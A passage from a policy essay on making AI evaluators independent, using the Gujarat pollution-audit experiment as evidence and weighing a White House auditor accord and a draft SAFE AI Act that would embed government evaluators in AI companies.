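Pollution audits provide good evidence for this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that, for randomly chosen factories, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements.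 The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The rechecks and payment rules changed along with the assignments, so the experiment does not show what random assignment would do alone. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than checking a judgment about whether a model is deceptive. An AI clearinghouse could still ask two organizations to assess the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. Its main practical difficulty would be finding enough qualified evaluators. If there are only four, they will all know one another, and the developers' former employees may end up running the clearinghouse as well.

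The White House Accord will increase the number of outside reviewers sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government expects minimum standards for the companies' internal controls a month later, by January 31, 2027, so an auditor hired in December may begin with whatever standards the company suggests.

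The Accord is voluntary and leaves companies to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. A large accounting firm could afford to lose one AI client more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it might also sell consulting to that client and lose that business too. The government could improve the arrangement cheaply by requiring companies to publish their auditors' terms and explain publicly why they replaced an auditor.

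The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the draft comes much closer to that model than METR's or Transluce's contracts do. A company cannot remove a government inspector by declining to renew a contract, and a retaliatory lawsuit would almost certainly fail. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and by early December nobody had formally introduced it.

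Government evaluators could still come under pressure from an administration that wants a company to succeed, and some might hope to work for that company later. They might also tell the public less than METR does. American bank supervisors have powers that METR lacks, but their examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish the report on itself without permission. If Congress copies that model for AI, it should also require the evaluators to publish their conclusions by a fixed deadline and to note wherever they have removed important evidence.
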